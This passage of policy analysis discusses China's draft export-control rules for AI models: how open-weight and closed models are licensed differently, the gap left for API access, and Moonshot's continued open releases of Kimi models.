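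The draft rules treat open and closed models differently. A Chinese company that wanted to install a restricted closed model in a foreign data centre would need an ordinary licence, while one that published the weights could use the simpler process. The draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an API, so a company could also avoid the rules by keeping its model on servers in China. Publishing the weights would be more attractive for a company like Moonshot, which has too few chips to serve its customers.

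The simplified licence would still let Beijing stop a release. The exemption protects models that are already public, such as Kimi K3, but not necessarily the next one. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft came out, so the draft hasn't ended large open releases. If Beijing started refusing licences while Chinese labs kept training and selling strong models, the break in the supply of open weights could help show whether they affect frontier progress.
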